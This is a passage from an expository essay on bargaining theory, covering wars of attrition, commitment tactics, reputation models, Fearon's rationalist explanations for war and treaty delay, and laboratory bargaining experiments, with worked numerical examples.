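Now suppose the choice is between ninety cents and ten. The equation becomes 90 × (1 − p) = 10 × p + 50 × (1 − p), and p rises to 0.8. The deal fails 64% of the time, and each person expects only 18 cents. In general, if the high demand is h cents, then p = (h − 50)/50 and a share p² of deals fail. The more lopsided the demands people can commit to, the more they lose. Someone who gives in to a demand for ninety cents gets ten, which is hardly better than no deal, so people will ask for so little only if demanding ninety is very likely to end in no deal.

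The efficient equilibria still exist when the demands are ninety and ten. If Ann and Bob both knew that she would ask for ninety and he for ten, their demands would never conflict. They lose money because neither knows which equilibrium they are in.

The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that two modest demands lead to a compromise. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob got only what they asked for, so that two demands for forty cents left twenty cents unclaimed. Asking for forty would then always yield forty, and each would ask for sixty with probability 1/3. They would fail to agree in one case in nine and leave twenty cents unclaimed in four cases in nine. Each would expect forty cents, so the average loss would be twenty cents instead of four.

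### Waiting for the other to concede

In the demand game, bargaining ends if both sides demand too much, but in practice people can usually keep arguing. Suppose Ann and Bob have each demanded sixty cents. The dispute ends only when one of them concedes and takes forty, and each day of deadlock costs each of them a cent. Economists call this a war of attrition, and the political scientist James Fearon has used it to explain why states put off agreements.

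In the symmetric equilibrium, each person concedes with the same probability every day. This probability must make the other person indifferent between conceding now and waiting another day. Waiting a day costs Bob a cent and brings him an extra twenty cents if Ann concedes that day, so the chance that she concedes must be 1/20, or 5%. Since either of them may concede, the deadlock has about a 10% chance of ending on any given day and lasts about ten days on average. At a cent a day each, they lose about twenty cents between them, which is the whole amount in dispute.

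The average total cost equals the amount in dispute, whatever the numbers. If D is the amount in dispute and c is each person's daily cost, each concedes at a rate of c/D, and the deadlock lasts D/(2c) days on average. The total cost is therefore 2c × D/(2c) = D. If waiting cost each person a tenth of a cent a day, the contest would last a hundred days on average and still cost twenty cents in total. If each demanded ninety cents, eighty cents would be in dispute and the average cost would be eighty cents. A single contest can cost far more or less than the average. In the original example, Ann and Bob would still be holding out after fifty days in about one contest in 150, and by then they would have spent the whole dollar.

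Ann and Bob each expect forty cents from this fight, no more than from conceding on the first day. That doesn't give Ann a reason to concede at once, because if Bob could count on her to do so, he would never concede himself. They would then be in one of the contest's efficient equilibria, in which one person always gives way immediately, and Ann would rather that person were Bob.

Both sides would do better taking fifty cents each than going through this contest. The model rules out that split only by assuming that their demands are fixed. A theory of delay has to explain why neither side will offer a compromise.

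### Commitments that may not hold

One reason is that backing down can be costly. Crawford built the first formal model of Schelling's tactics in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates it more simply. Ann and Bob announce demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to more than a dollar, each privately learns how much it would cost to back down. With probability q, the cost is more than a dollar, so that person won't back down. Otherwise it is zero. Each then decides whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. If both back down, each gets the other's offer and they split the rest equally.

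Suppose q is 0.2 and Bob is going to ask for fifty cents. Ann could ask for fifty too and be sure of getting it. If she asks for sixty instead and Bob can back down, his best choice is to do so.

- In 20% of cases, Ann is stuck. She gets sixty cents if Bob can back down and nothing if he is stuck too, so she averages 48 cents.
- In the other 80%, she can back down, and does. She gets fifty cents if Bob is stuck. If both back down, they share the disputed ten cents and she gets 55. She averages 54 cents.

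The bolder demand is worth 52.8 cents to her, more than the 50 cents she would get from an even split, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Bob can reason in the same way. The game has an equilibrium in which both ask for 60 cents, and in 4% of cases both are stuck and lose the dollar. The failure rate is the same as in the demand game, but here chance determines who can back down, and neither player chooses at random.

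For any q, there is an equilibrium in which deals fail with probability q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure, because a bargainer who demands too much can usually expect the other side to be able to back down.

These results depend on an all-or-nothing cost of retreat. Dutta also considers costs that can take any value from zero to more than a dollar, which both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. A greedier demand then also makes the opponent more likely to stand firm, because he has less to gain by accepting. This is enough to prevent disagreement altogether if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are sufficiently likely.

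How much each side would lose by backing down often becomes public during a dispute. Dutta's example is the activist Anna Hazare, who opposed the Indian government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides stated their demands, nobody knew whom the public would support. Large rallies then showed that Hazare would lose a great deal of credibility by retreating and that the government would lose less, and the government backed down.

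By contrast, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen assumed in 2008 that an attempted commitment holds with a fixed probability, however greedy the demand. Both parties then demand the entire dollar. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), they let commitments wear off at random and allowed negotiators to make new ones, which produces a war of attrition. The losses from commitment tactics therefore depend largely on whether an extreme demand makes the other side less likely to concede.

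When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule also affects whether the outcome is efficient. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. Each declaration has a given chance of binding the negotiator who makes it. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient because a majority can leave out a member who insists on too much.

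### Pretending to be obstinate

A bargainer may hold out even if she would face no penalty for backing down. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) added to Rubinstein's model a small chance that each bargainer is obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A reasonable bargainer can profit by acting the same way, because the other side can't tell whether she is obstinate.

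This explains why neither party offers a compromise. If Ann proposes fifty cents after demanding sixty, she reveals that she isn't obstinate, while Bob still might be. Abreu and Gul prove that when the parties can make offers in quick succession, the first to reveal this gives in to the other's demand almost at once. Offering a compromise therefore gets a party little more than accepting the other's demand would, so each side either sticks to its own demand or accepts the other's in full.

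Suppose both demand sixty cents, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and a day's delay reduces the value of any payment by 1%. Waiting another day costs Bob 1% of the forty cents he could have now, or 0.4 cents. He will wait only if Ann has at least a 2% chance of giving up the extra twenty cents that day. Each therefore concedes at a rate of 2% a day, and the dispute typically lasts several weeks. A reasonable person can expect to get only forty cents.

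Unlike the simple war of attrition, this one has a final date. Reasonable people gradually give up, so anyone still holding out looks more and more likely to be obstinate. After about 230 days, each side is certain that the other is obstinate, and nobody concedes after that. Both sides must become certain at the same moment. If Bob were going to become certain about Ann first, a reasonable Bob would concede that day. Ann would expect this and stop conceding shortly before, so Bob would no longer have a reason to wait.

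In this model, a bargainer gains by demanding less. If Ann demands 55 cents while Bob still demands 60, and each still has a 1% chance of being obstinate, Bob gives in at once 40% of the time. Ann can then expect 46 cents instead of 40. Her smaller demand leaves more for Bob if he concedes, so he loses more by waiting, and a reasonable Ann has to concede faster to keep him waiting. If she hasn't conceded, he therefore becomes convinced sooner that she is obstinate. If each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, Bob gives in at once 78% of the time.

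Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. If obstinate people make many different demands that others can imitate, the shares also approach those in Rubinstein's model. The theory can therefore explain long disputes only where the parties take the possibility of obstinacy seriously. Abreu and Gul think they would in many settings. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested a laboratory version of the model and found that people do imitate obstinate bargainers.

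### Renegotiating or tossing a coin

In each of these cases, one could object that if Ann and Bob can see they are about to waste part of the dollar, they should stop and agree on something better.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two parties who can each retreat from a demand at a cost that rises with the size of the concession. Each side knows the other's cost. If neither retreats, they make new demands in the next period. Some equilibria involve delay, and in these the parties may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. But if the parties drop any plan that leaves both of them worse off than another equilibrium would, they agree at once, because a pair who expect to split a dollar evenly next month can do so today. Dutta associates this result with bargainers who are familiar with each other. Strangers may find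 it harder because they have to agree on which better plan to adopt, and each may prefer a different one.

Renegotiation can also undo a commitment if the people able to cancel it can be reached. In Schelling's house example, the seller can offer a modest sum to the third party who took the buyer's bet in exchange for cancelling it. If he refuses, she threatens to sell for $16,000, which would leave him with nothing from the bet. Cancelling the bet puts the buyer and seller back where they started, with a range of possible prices and nothing to single one out. This approach is impractical if the buyer has bet with dozens of people, and impossible if a negotiator has staked her reputation with the public, because there is nobody to approach.

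A coin toss can remove the uncertainty over which equilibrium the parties are in. Before writing down their demands, Ann and Bob agree that heads means she asks for 60 cents and he asks for 40, and tails the reverse. Each now expects 50 cents instead of 48. If the demands are 90 and 10, each expects 50 instead of 18. They don't need a court to enforce the result, because if Bob loses the toss and expects Ann to ask for 90, his best choice is to ask for 10. A toss also works in the war of attrition. The loser takes 40 cents immediately, which is as much as he could have expected from the fight.

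When two sides settle a dispute by coin toss, the loser will comply willingly only if losing is still better than having no deal. Schelling describes two neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth eight hours of their time a week, while running it takes one person ten. The troop would leave them six hours better off in total. But if they tossed a coin to decide who runs it, the loser would give up ten hours for something worth eight, and would prefer no troop. They would need either a way to enforce the toss or a side payment. If the winner did five hours of gardening for the loser, each would come out three hours ahead.

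The parties also have to agree on the coin's odds. A fair coin is a natural focal point for two people in the same position, but a party that thinks it is stronger may demand better odds, and then they are bargaining over the odds instead of the dollar.

The best time to agree on a coin toss is before either side has made a demand. Once both sides have made commitments they can't break, a toss can't help. If both are only pretending to be obstinate, whoever suggests a toss reveals the pretence, because a truly obstinate person would never risk getting less than she demands.

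## Theory: why states delay agreements or fight

Two states that can't agree on how to divide the gains from a deal may go to war, or spend decades without a treaty that both want. The political scientist James Fearon applied bargaining theory to both outcomes.

### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are costly and that both sides know this before they fight. He treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war against state B, the winner would take all of a disputed territory, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. On average, war would leave A with 50% of the value (60 − 10) and B with 30% (40 − 10). Any split that gives A between 50% and 70% is therefore better for both than fighting. This bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where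 p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. Its width equals the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Even when each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses, both would gain more from a split inside the bargaining range, so this common explanation for war doesn't show why states fight instead of settling. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force is not enough to explain it either, since nothing stops them from settling.

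The argument needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer a gamble to a certain share of the same average value (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception). The stakes must also be divisible.

Some stakes look indivisible. In the example above, giving B's whole territory to A would leave B with nothing, which is worse for B than war. But Fearon thinks indivisibility is rarely decisive, because states can pay each other, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two princes could in principle have alternated,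 but their subjects would never have accepted it. So the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics or convention, and the task is to explain why leaders can't arrange a substitute for division.

Powell (2006) argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. If A and B both claim a throne and A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, a lottery with the same odds would avoid the bloodshed, but the loser might then fight anyway.

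### Bluffing about strength

Both sides may be too optimistic about winning. If A puts its own chance of victory at 60% and B puts its own at 70%, A wants at least 50% of the territory and B at least 60%, so no split satisfies both. But as Fearon points out, if both governments are rational, each would realise that the other might know something it didn't. They could pool what they know, agree on a common estimate and find a split that satisfies both. A theory of war based on optimism therefore also has to explain why they don't do this.

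He answers that each side can gain by lying. Suppose A knows its own cost of war but not B's, which may be 10% or 30% of the territory's value. B will accept a demand for 70% whatever its costs, but will accept a demand for 90% only if they are high. If B refuses, the war leaves A with 50% on average. When A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's costs are high, demanding 90% yields an average of 74% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50), compared with a safe 70%. A therefore demands 90% and accepts a 40% risk of war. The seller who charged fifty cents for her object made the same trade-off, but she risked losing only the sale.

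B can't remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would make the same announcement if they were high. A government can make a warning more convincing by mobilising troops, or by making the threat in public so that voters would punish it for backing down. A government that wasn't prepared to fight would hesitate to take these steps, which is why they are informative, but they can also make war more likely.

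In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor concealed how strongly he was backing Austria, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

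Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies. It had repeatedly offered compromises, and Russia might have accepted one if it had known what Japan knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

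Fearon questions how often secrets about military strength cause wars. If they mattered much, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revised their views of how *willing* the enemy was to fight. He suggests that governments may disagree about their chances of winning mainly because wars are complicated and people reason about them imperfectly.

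Hidden information also can't explain why one crisis ends in war and a similar one doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Deals that would not last

Two states may fight even if they know everything about each other, because one of them couldn't be trusted to keep a deal later. Suppose A and B can divide $100 million a year from a province, and each values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today. The stream of income is worth $1 billion. B has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing stronger, and B's chance will be 30% from next year on. A war would cost each side $100 million.

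B can expect $600 million from fighting now. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only $200 million to it, so A could then push B's share down to $20 million a year. Even if A gave B all of this year's income, waiting would be worth only $280 million to B in today's value. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave B $65 million a year than with war now. The split would be worth $650 million to B and $350 million to A, which could expect only $200 million from fighting. But A can't commit to keep paying once it is stronger, so B attacks. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

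An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, suppose A's chance of victory is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 65% of the territory, and B only if A gets at most 55%, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme choice and finds no evidence that they reasoned this way even in 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

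Territory can create the same difficulty when holding it makes a state stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War.

Wars of this kind are enforcement problems. An arbitrator could propose $65 million a year for B, and both states would prefer that to war, yet B would still attack because it wouldn't expect the payments to continue. Bargaining costs therefore include wars that result from bluffing but not those that result from an inability to commit. It is hard to say how many wars are of each type. The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which would make most of them enforcement problems. But Fearon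 suspects that preventive motives usually combine with other causes. In 1914, they may have made Germany more willing to gamble on Russia's response.

### Bargaining first, enforcing later

In the 1980s, many scholars sorted international problems into two types. In coordination games, states must agree on one of several acceptable arrangements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every treaty involves both problems, because states must first agree on terms and then comply with them.

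His model has two states and two possible treaties. Each state prefers a different treaty, but both prefer either one to none. In the first phase, each holds out for its preferred treaty in a war of attrition until one gives way. In the second, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either can profit from cheating until the other detects it, after which both stop cooperating for good.

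Suppose a state gains $6 billion a year from the treaty it prefers and $5 billion from the other, compared with having no treaty. Whether the states will comply determines whether the terms are worth fighting over, so it helps to begin with the second phase. Let cheating bring $15 billion a year until detection, and nothing afterwards. If r is the yearly discount rate and T the number of years before detection, the state with the worse terms will comply when

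5/r ≥ (15/r) × (1 − e^(−rT))

The left side is the value of complying forever and the right side is the value of cheating until discovery. The condition simplifies to r × T ≤ ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At a discount rate of 10%, the state complies if the other side would detect cheating within about four years. At 5%, it complies even if detection would take eight years. This part of the result matches the standard view in political science that cooperation is easier to sustain when states are patient, or have a long "shadow of the future".

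The first phase works the other way. A state that outlasts its opponent gains an extra $1 billion a year, which is worth $10 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting costs it $5 billion a year, the amount it could have had by accepting the worse treaty. As with Ann and Bob, each state therefore concedes at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5, a year, so the deadlock lasts a year on average and has a 63% chance of ending within the first year. At a discount rate of 5%, the prize is worth $20 billion, each state concedes half as fast, and the average delay is two years. At 1%, it is ten years. In general, the average delay is

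D / (r × (S − D))

where D is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse terms, here $1 billion, and S is the two states' combined yearly gain from a treaty, here $11 billion. Halving the discount rate thus doubles the time that cheating can go undetected without wrecking the treaty, but it also doubles the time the states take to agree on one.

When the discount rate falls from 10% to 1%, the average number of years without a treaty rises tenfold. By the states' own reckoning, the longer delay is no worse, because the average loss still equals the amount in dispute, which here is one eleventh of the treaty's total value.

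These averages describe the equilibrium with the most delay. In others, one state may give way immediately, so Fearon predicts long standoffs only in some cases where states are patient. He also considers the case where neither state knows how much the other loses by going without a treaty. Suppose the worse treaty is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion a year to each state, and the better one $1 billion more. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that values the worse treaty at $1.5 billion holds out for about four years, and one that values it at $1.1 billion holds out for about seventeen years. Holding out shows the other side that a state can manage without a deal. Here too, more patient states take longer to agree.

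Fearon acknowledges that assuming only two possible treaties is a serious limitation. States can usually propose a compromise, and informed parties who can offer any split should agree at once. He replies that a new offer can be hard to make when a government has to win over ministries and interest groups for each one. In Abreu and Gul's model, obstinate bargainers also end up in a war of attrition when any split is possible. Still, in some models with hidden information, delay disappears as the parties lose less by waiting. Fearon concludes that bargaining theory doesn't settle whether his result would hold if states could make any offer.

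### Cheating, relative gains or division

Fearon's explanation competes with two older ones. Neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane attributed failed cooperation mainly to fear of cheating, and valued international institutions for helping states monitor one another. Realists such as Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a profitable deal because its partner would gain more and could later use the added strength against it.

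The three explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a new satellite exposed every breach of a proposed arms treaty. If the two governments had feared cheating, they should begin to negotiate seriously. If each had feared that the other would gain more, the satellite would change little, but they should sign readily with a partner that could never threaten them. Their leaders should also worry in private about how the other side would use its new strength. If they had disagreed over how to divide the gains, the satellite could even prolong the dispute, because whichever side won better terms could count on keeping them. Talks should then drag on where compliance is easy to check and the parties expect a treaty to last, and concessions should come when a deadline makes further waiting useless.

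Trade talks fit the last description fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of global tariff negotiations, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Between 1990 and 1993, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass in the Uruguay Round while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also cites research on the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little evidence that fear of cheating hampered the talks.

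He is less persuaded by the evidence for relative gains. Grieco studied trade talks between the United States and the European Community, where neither side seems to have feared military threats from the other. Governments did worry about their own high-technology firms, but a government can want a larger share for its firms without fearing what its partner will do with the rest. Even a real fear of relative gains should block a deal only if the states can't find a division that preserves the balance between them. If they can't find one because they disagree over shares, the relative-gains problem depends on a bargaining problem.

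Fearon expected patient states to have longer standoffs. He had no good way to measure governments' discount rates, so he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last, which he called the best he could do. Governments often agree quickly on joint interventions in currency markets, which are brief. Disputes over borders, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, can last for decades, and so can civil wars, in which factions bargain over a constitution. But borders and constitutions differ from currency deals in much more than duration, so this is weak evidence that patience causes the delay.

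When more than two states are bargaining, one that holds out also risks being left behind. During the negotiations over the Single European Act, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free-trade area without Britain. A state whose participation is essential doesn't face this risk, so it has less reason to settle quickly.

Fearon's main caveat is that studying stalled talks exaggerates the importance of disputes over dividing the gains. Governments that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously, so many of the resulting failures never appear in the record of negotiations. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom add that states may sign only shallow treaties because they couldn't enforce deeper ones. Stalled talks can therefore show that disputes over shares matter, but not that they matter more than cheating. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's claim,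 which concerns only the obstacles that remain once monitoring and enforcement are set aside.

To reduce the bias, Fearon proposes studying a whole policy area over many years, including years without serious negotiations. He tried this with nuclear arms control. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it suspected they would be used to spy. Serious bargaining in the early 1960s produced a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. Spy satellites then made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles, and the two governments argued mostly about which weapons to count and how many each side could have. Up to this point, the history supports the neoliberals at least as much as Fearon.

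But Fearon also found signs that American leaders in the 1950s were holding out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Fearon reads this as the reasoning of someone in a war of attrition. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement with Moscow they could conceive of. If he is right, there was no bargaining range at the time, so the dispute over terms did not block a deal.

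### Delay instead of war

In the example where A demanded 90% of a territory, B had to accept or fight. Real governments can also refuse and make another offer. Germany initially demanded the entire French Congo in the Agadir crisis of 1911 and settled for much less after several rounds of talks, with no fighting. Hidden information need not lead to war when a state can reply in this way, as Leventoğlu and Tarar argue in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*

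Robert Powell had already studied a model with counteroffers in which war still followed whenever the first offer was too low. In his model, a state could go to war only in rounds when the other side made the offer. A dissatisfied state therefore could not back its own proposals with an immediate threat of war and gained nothing by making them. Leventoğlu and Tarar's model lets states fight in any round. If the dissatisfied state is patient enough, this model has equilibria in which it answers a low offer with a counteroffer that the other side accepts, avoiding war.

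Suppose state B would get 30% of the territory by fighting now or 35% from a deal in the next round, and would hold none of it while waiting. B will wait if it values next round's payoffs at more than 30/35, or about 86%, of today's. A leader who expects to lose office soon may value them less than that and fight now. Slow communications, an enemy who is mobilising, and public threats that a leader can't take back can also lead a state to fight rather than wait. On this view, private information leads to war mainly when a state also has some reason to hurry.

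Patience can thus prevent war in this model, but it prolongs standoffs in Fearon's. Equilibria with a risk of war still exist at every level of patience, though Leventoğlu and Tarar consider the peaceful equilibria more plausible when both kinds exist.

Patience doesn't help in every model that allows further offers. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) let the state that made the first demand make another after a refusal instead of fighting. This changes how both sides behave, but the effect fades as they become more patient, and the outcome approaches that of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B hardly minds waiting, it can refuse the first demand even when its war costs are high, be mistaken for a B with low costs, and get a better offer later. A can then no longer infer from a refusal which kind of opponent it faces. Whether patience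 reduces the risk of war may therefore depend on whether the dissatisfied state can make its own offers.

Schelling worried that giving in once invites further demands. When B accepts a demand for 90%, A learns that B's costs of war are high. But 90% is already the most that an opponent with such high costs would concede, so A has no reason to demand more.

### Claiming to be vulnerable

States can also misstate how much an agreement would expose them to later pressure. A country that closes its protected industries under a trade deal will find it hard to reopen them, and its partner can exploit this by demanding new terms. In principle, the less exposed country could compensate the other in advance. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, shows why this may fail when each country alone knows how exposed it is.

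Suppose a deep trade agreement would bring two countries $100 million and a shallow one $60 million, and that a vulnerable country needs $20 million in compensation before it will risk the deep one. A country that isn't vulnerable gains by claiming to be. If its partner is vulnerable, it avoids paying the $20 million, and if its partner isn't, it might receive $20 million. Each country therefore has reason to disbelieve the other's claim. They may settle for the shallow agreement and lose $40 million, although $20 million would have compensated a vulnerable partner. Urpelainen finds that deep cooperation between unequally exposed countries can fail in this way even when its total benefits are very large.

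Between 1983 and 1985, France and West Germany tried to agree to build a fighter aircraft together. West Germany wanted an equal partnership. France would not accept one without a substantial side payment, partly because it feared that the Germans would use the technology to compete with it in export markets. The two countries never agreed on how to divide the work and the gains. Canada had similar worries about its 1988 free-trade agreement with the United States, since American threats to cancel would carry more weight once Canadian industry had adapted to the deal. Canada still signed the agreement and made most of the concessions.

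In this model, the countries dispute compensation because they fear later renegotiation. If both could bind themselves to the original terms, neither would need to be paid for the risk. Urpelainen suggests handing decisions to an international organisation, so that no one would need to find out which country is vulnerable. But this works only where states can delegate the policy itself. The World Trade Organization, for example, can rule on a dispute but can't directly change a member's tariffs.

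## Laboratory experiments on dividing a known gain

Fearon and Evangelista could read the same American documents and disagree about whether there had been any deal to reach. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the bargaining range themselves. They decide how much money is available, what each person gets without a deal, and who knows what. They can change one of these conditions for a random half of the pairs. If those pairs fail to agree more often than the others, the change is the likely cause.

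### Splitting money face to face

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested the Coase theorem in 1982 by seating two people together with a list of payoffs that both could read. A coin toss made one of them the controller, who could choose an outcome alone. In one version, the controller could take $12 and leave the other person nothing. If the two agreed on a different outcome, they could divide $14 as they liked.

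Nearly all pairs took the $14, so they lost almost none of the surplus. More surprisingly, most pairs took $7 each, which left the controller $5 worse off than if she had refused to deal. Nash's solution would have given her $13 and the other person $1, so that each gained a dollar from the agreement. In a 1985 follow-up by Hoffman and Spitzer, controllers who had to win a game to get the role, and were told they had earned it, kept considerably more.

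Clear legal rights may matter less for efficiency than the Coase theorem suggests. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, tested whether people need well-defined rights to reach efficient deals and found that such rights had only a limited effect.

These results suggest that two people dividing a known sum rarely end up like Bostrom's pair. But Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects had an obvious fair split available and could talk until they reached it.

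People lose more of the money in the ultimatum game, which allows no discussion. One person proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Players in a typical experiment therefore lost about a sixth of the money.

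Responders in ultimatum games rejected low offers more often than generous ones. Someone who turns down two dollars out of ten prefers nothing to a share she considers insulting, which narrows the range of divisions both sides would accept. A deal is still possible, because most responders accept something close to half. A proposer whose offer fails has misjudged how little the other person would take, like the seller who priced her object at fifty cents. Offers therefore fail because responders dislike unfair shares and only they know how strongly.

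Oosterbeek and his co-authors found that people reject offers less often when the sum is larger. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested very large sums with villagers in north-east India, where some pairs divided many months' worth of local wages. At the highest stakes almost nobody refused, even when the offer was a small fraction of the total. If governments behaved like these villagers, wounded pride would rarely block a hugely valuable treaty. But the villagers could spend the money they accepted, whereas a minister who accepted a tenth of a treaty's gains would have to defend the terms to a parliament and to voters, who might care more about the insult than about their own small part of the benefit.

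### Two fair answers and a deadline

An even split is less obvious when people can measure equality in two ways. In experiments that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1982, pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one person and $5 for the other. Fifty tickets each would give them equal chances of winning, while 20 tickets for the person with the $20 prize and 80 for the other would give them equal expected winnings of $4 each.

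When the person with the smaller prize knew both amounts, agreements clustered around these two divisions. The two divisions acted as competing focal points.

Pairs in experiments like these often settle at the last moment. Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported in 1988 that agreements bunched in the final seconds before the deadline. Varying the prizes and people's information changed the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Lawsuits show a similar pattern. Gerald Williams found in 1983 that 70% of the cases in one sample settled in the last thirty days before trial. That figure may or may not include the 13% that settled on the day of trial.

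In the laboratory, the money keeps its full value until the deadline, so pairs lose money only when they run out of time. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* compares pairs under different amounts of time pressure. Pairs under more pressure made much the same opening proposals and concessions, but they more often failed to agree and less often agreed on an equal split. The increase in failures was larger when the first proposals conflicted more.

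The deadline in a laboratory is also final. Governments that miss a deadline can usually meet again, as the United States and the European Community did in the Uruguay Round. Some laboratory failures are therefore disputes that governments would have settled eventually. The experiments also provide little evidence about the harm done by years of delay.

### When only one side knows the amount

A company usually knows more about its profits than its workers do, so the two sides may bargain over a sum that only the company knows. *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the most common situation in everyday bargaining.

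Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher studied bargaining in 1991 over a sum that could be large or small. To see what theory predicts, suppose Ann knows whether there is $6 or $1 to divide, while Bob knows only that the two are equally likely. If Bob always settles for an amount the small sum can cover, he gets at most $1. If he insists on a large amount and lets talks fail when the sum is small, he could get as much as $6 half the time, or up to $3 on average. He can therefore do better by insisting. If the small sum were $4, he could get up to $4 without risking a failure, and insisting on more would no longer make him better off.

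Forsythe and his colleagues ran both kinds of game. As theory predicts, pairs failed to agree more often in games where the uninformed person had a reason to be tough, and they failed mostly when the sum was small.

Fairness makes this problem harder. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, prove that when the sum can take many values, bargainers can't both always agree and always split it equally. Suppose only Ann knows the sum, which is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from one to six. If every negotiation ends in a deal, Ann will claim whichever sum leads to the smallest payment, so Bob has to receive the same amount whatever the sum is. He can't receive more than $1, the smallest possible sum, even when Ann has $6.

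Equal splits avoid this unfairness, but then Ann needs a reason not to understate the sum. If she has $6 and says so, she keeps $3. If she claims to have $5 and pays Bob half of that, she keeps $3.50. She will be honest only if a claim of $5 leads to a deal at most six times in seven, since 6/7 of $3.50 is $3. The same argument applies at each step down:

| Sum to divide | Lowest failure rate with equal splits |
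|---|---|
| $6 | 0 |
| $5 | 1/7 |
| $4 | 2/7 |
| $3 | 3/7 |
| $2 | 4/7 |
| $1 | 5/7 |

When one person can lie about the total, insisting on equal shares would cost the pair about 24% of the money on average.

In an experiment by Camerer and colleagues, pairs had ten seconds to reach a deal on a computer screen, and they failed less often as the sum grew. Pairs tended to split small sums equally, while their deals over large sums were mostly close to either an equal split or the low fixed payment. The bargainers' early moves were about as useful as the size of the sum for predicting which pairs would fail.

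### One lawsuit, read from two sides

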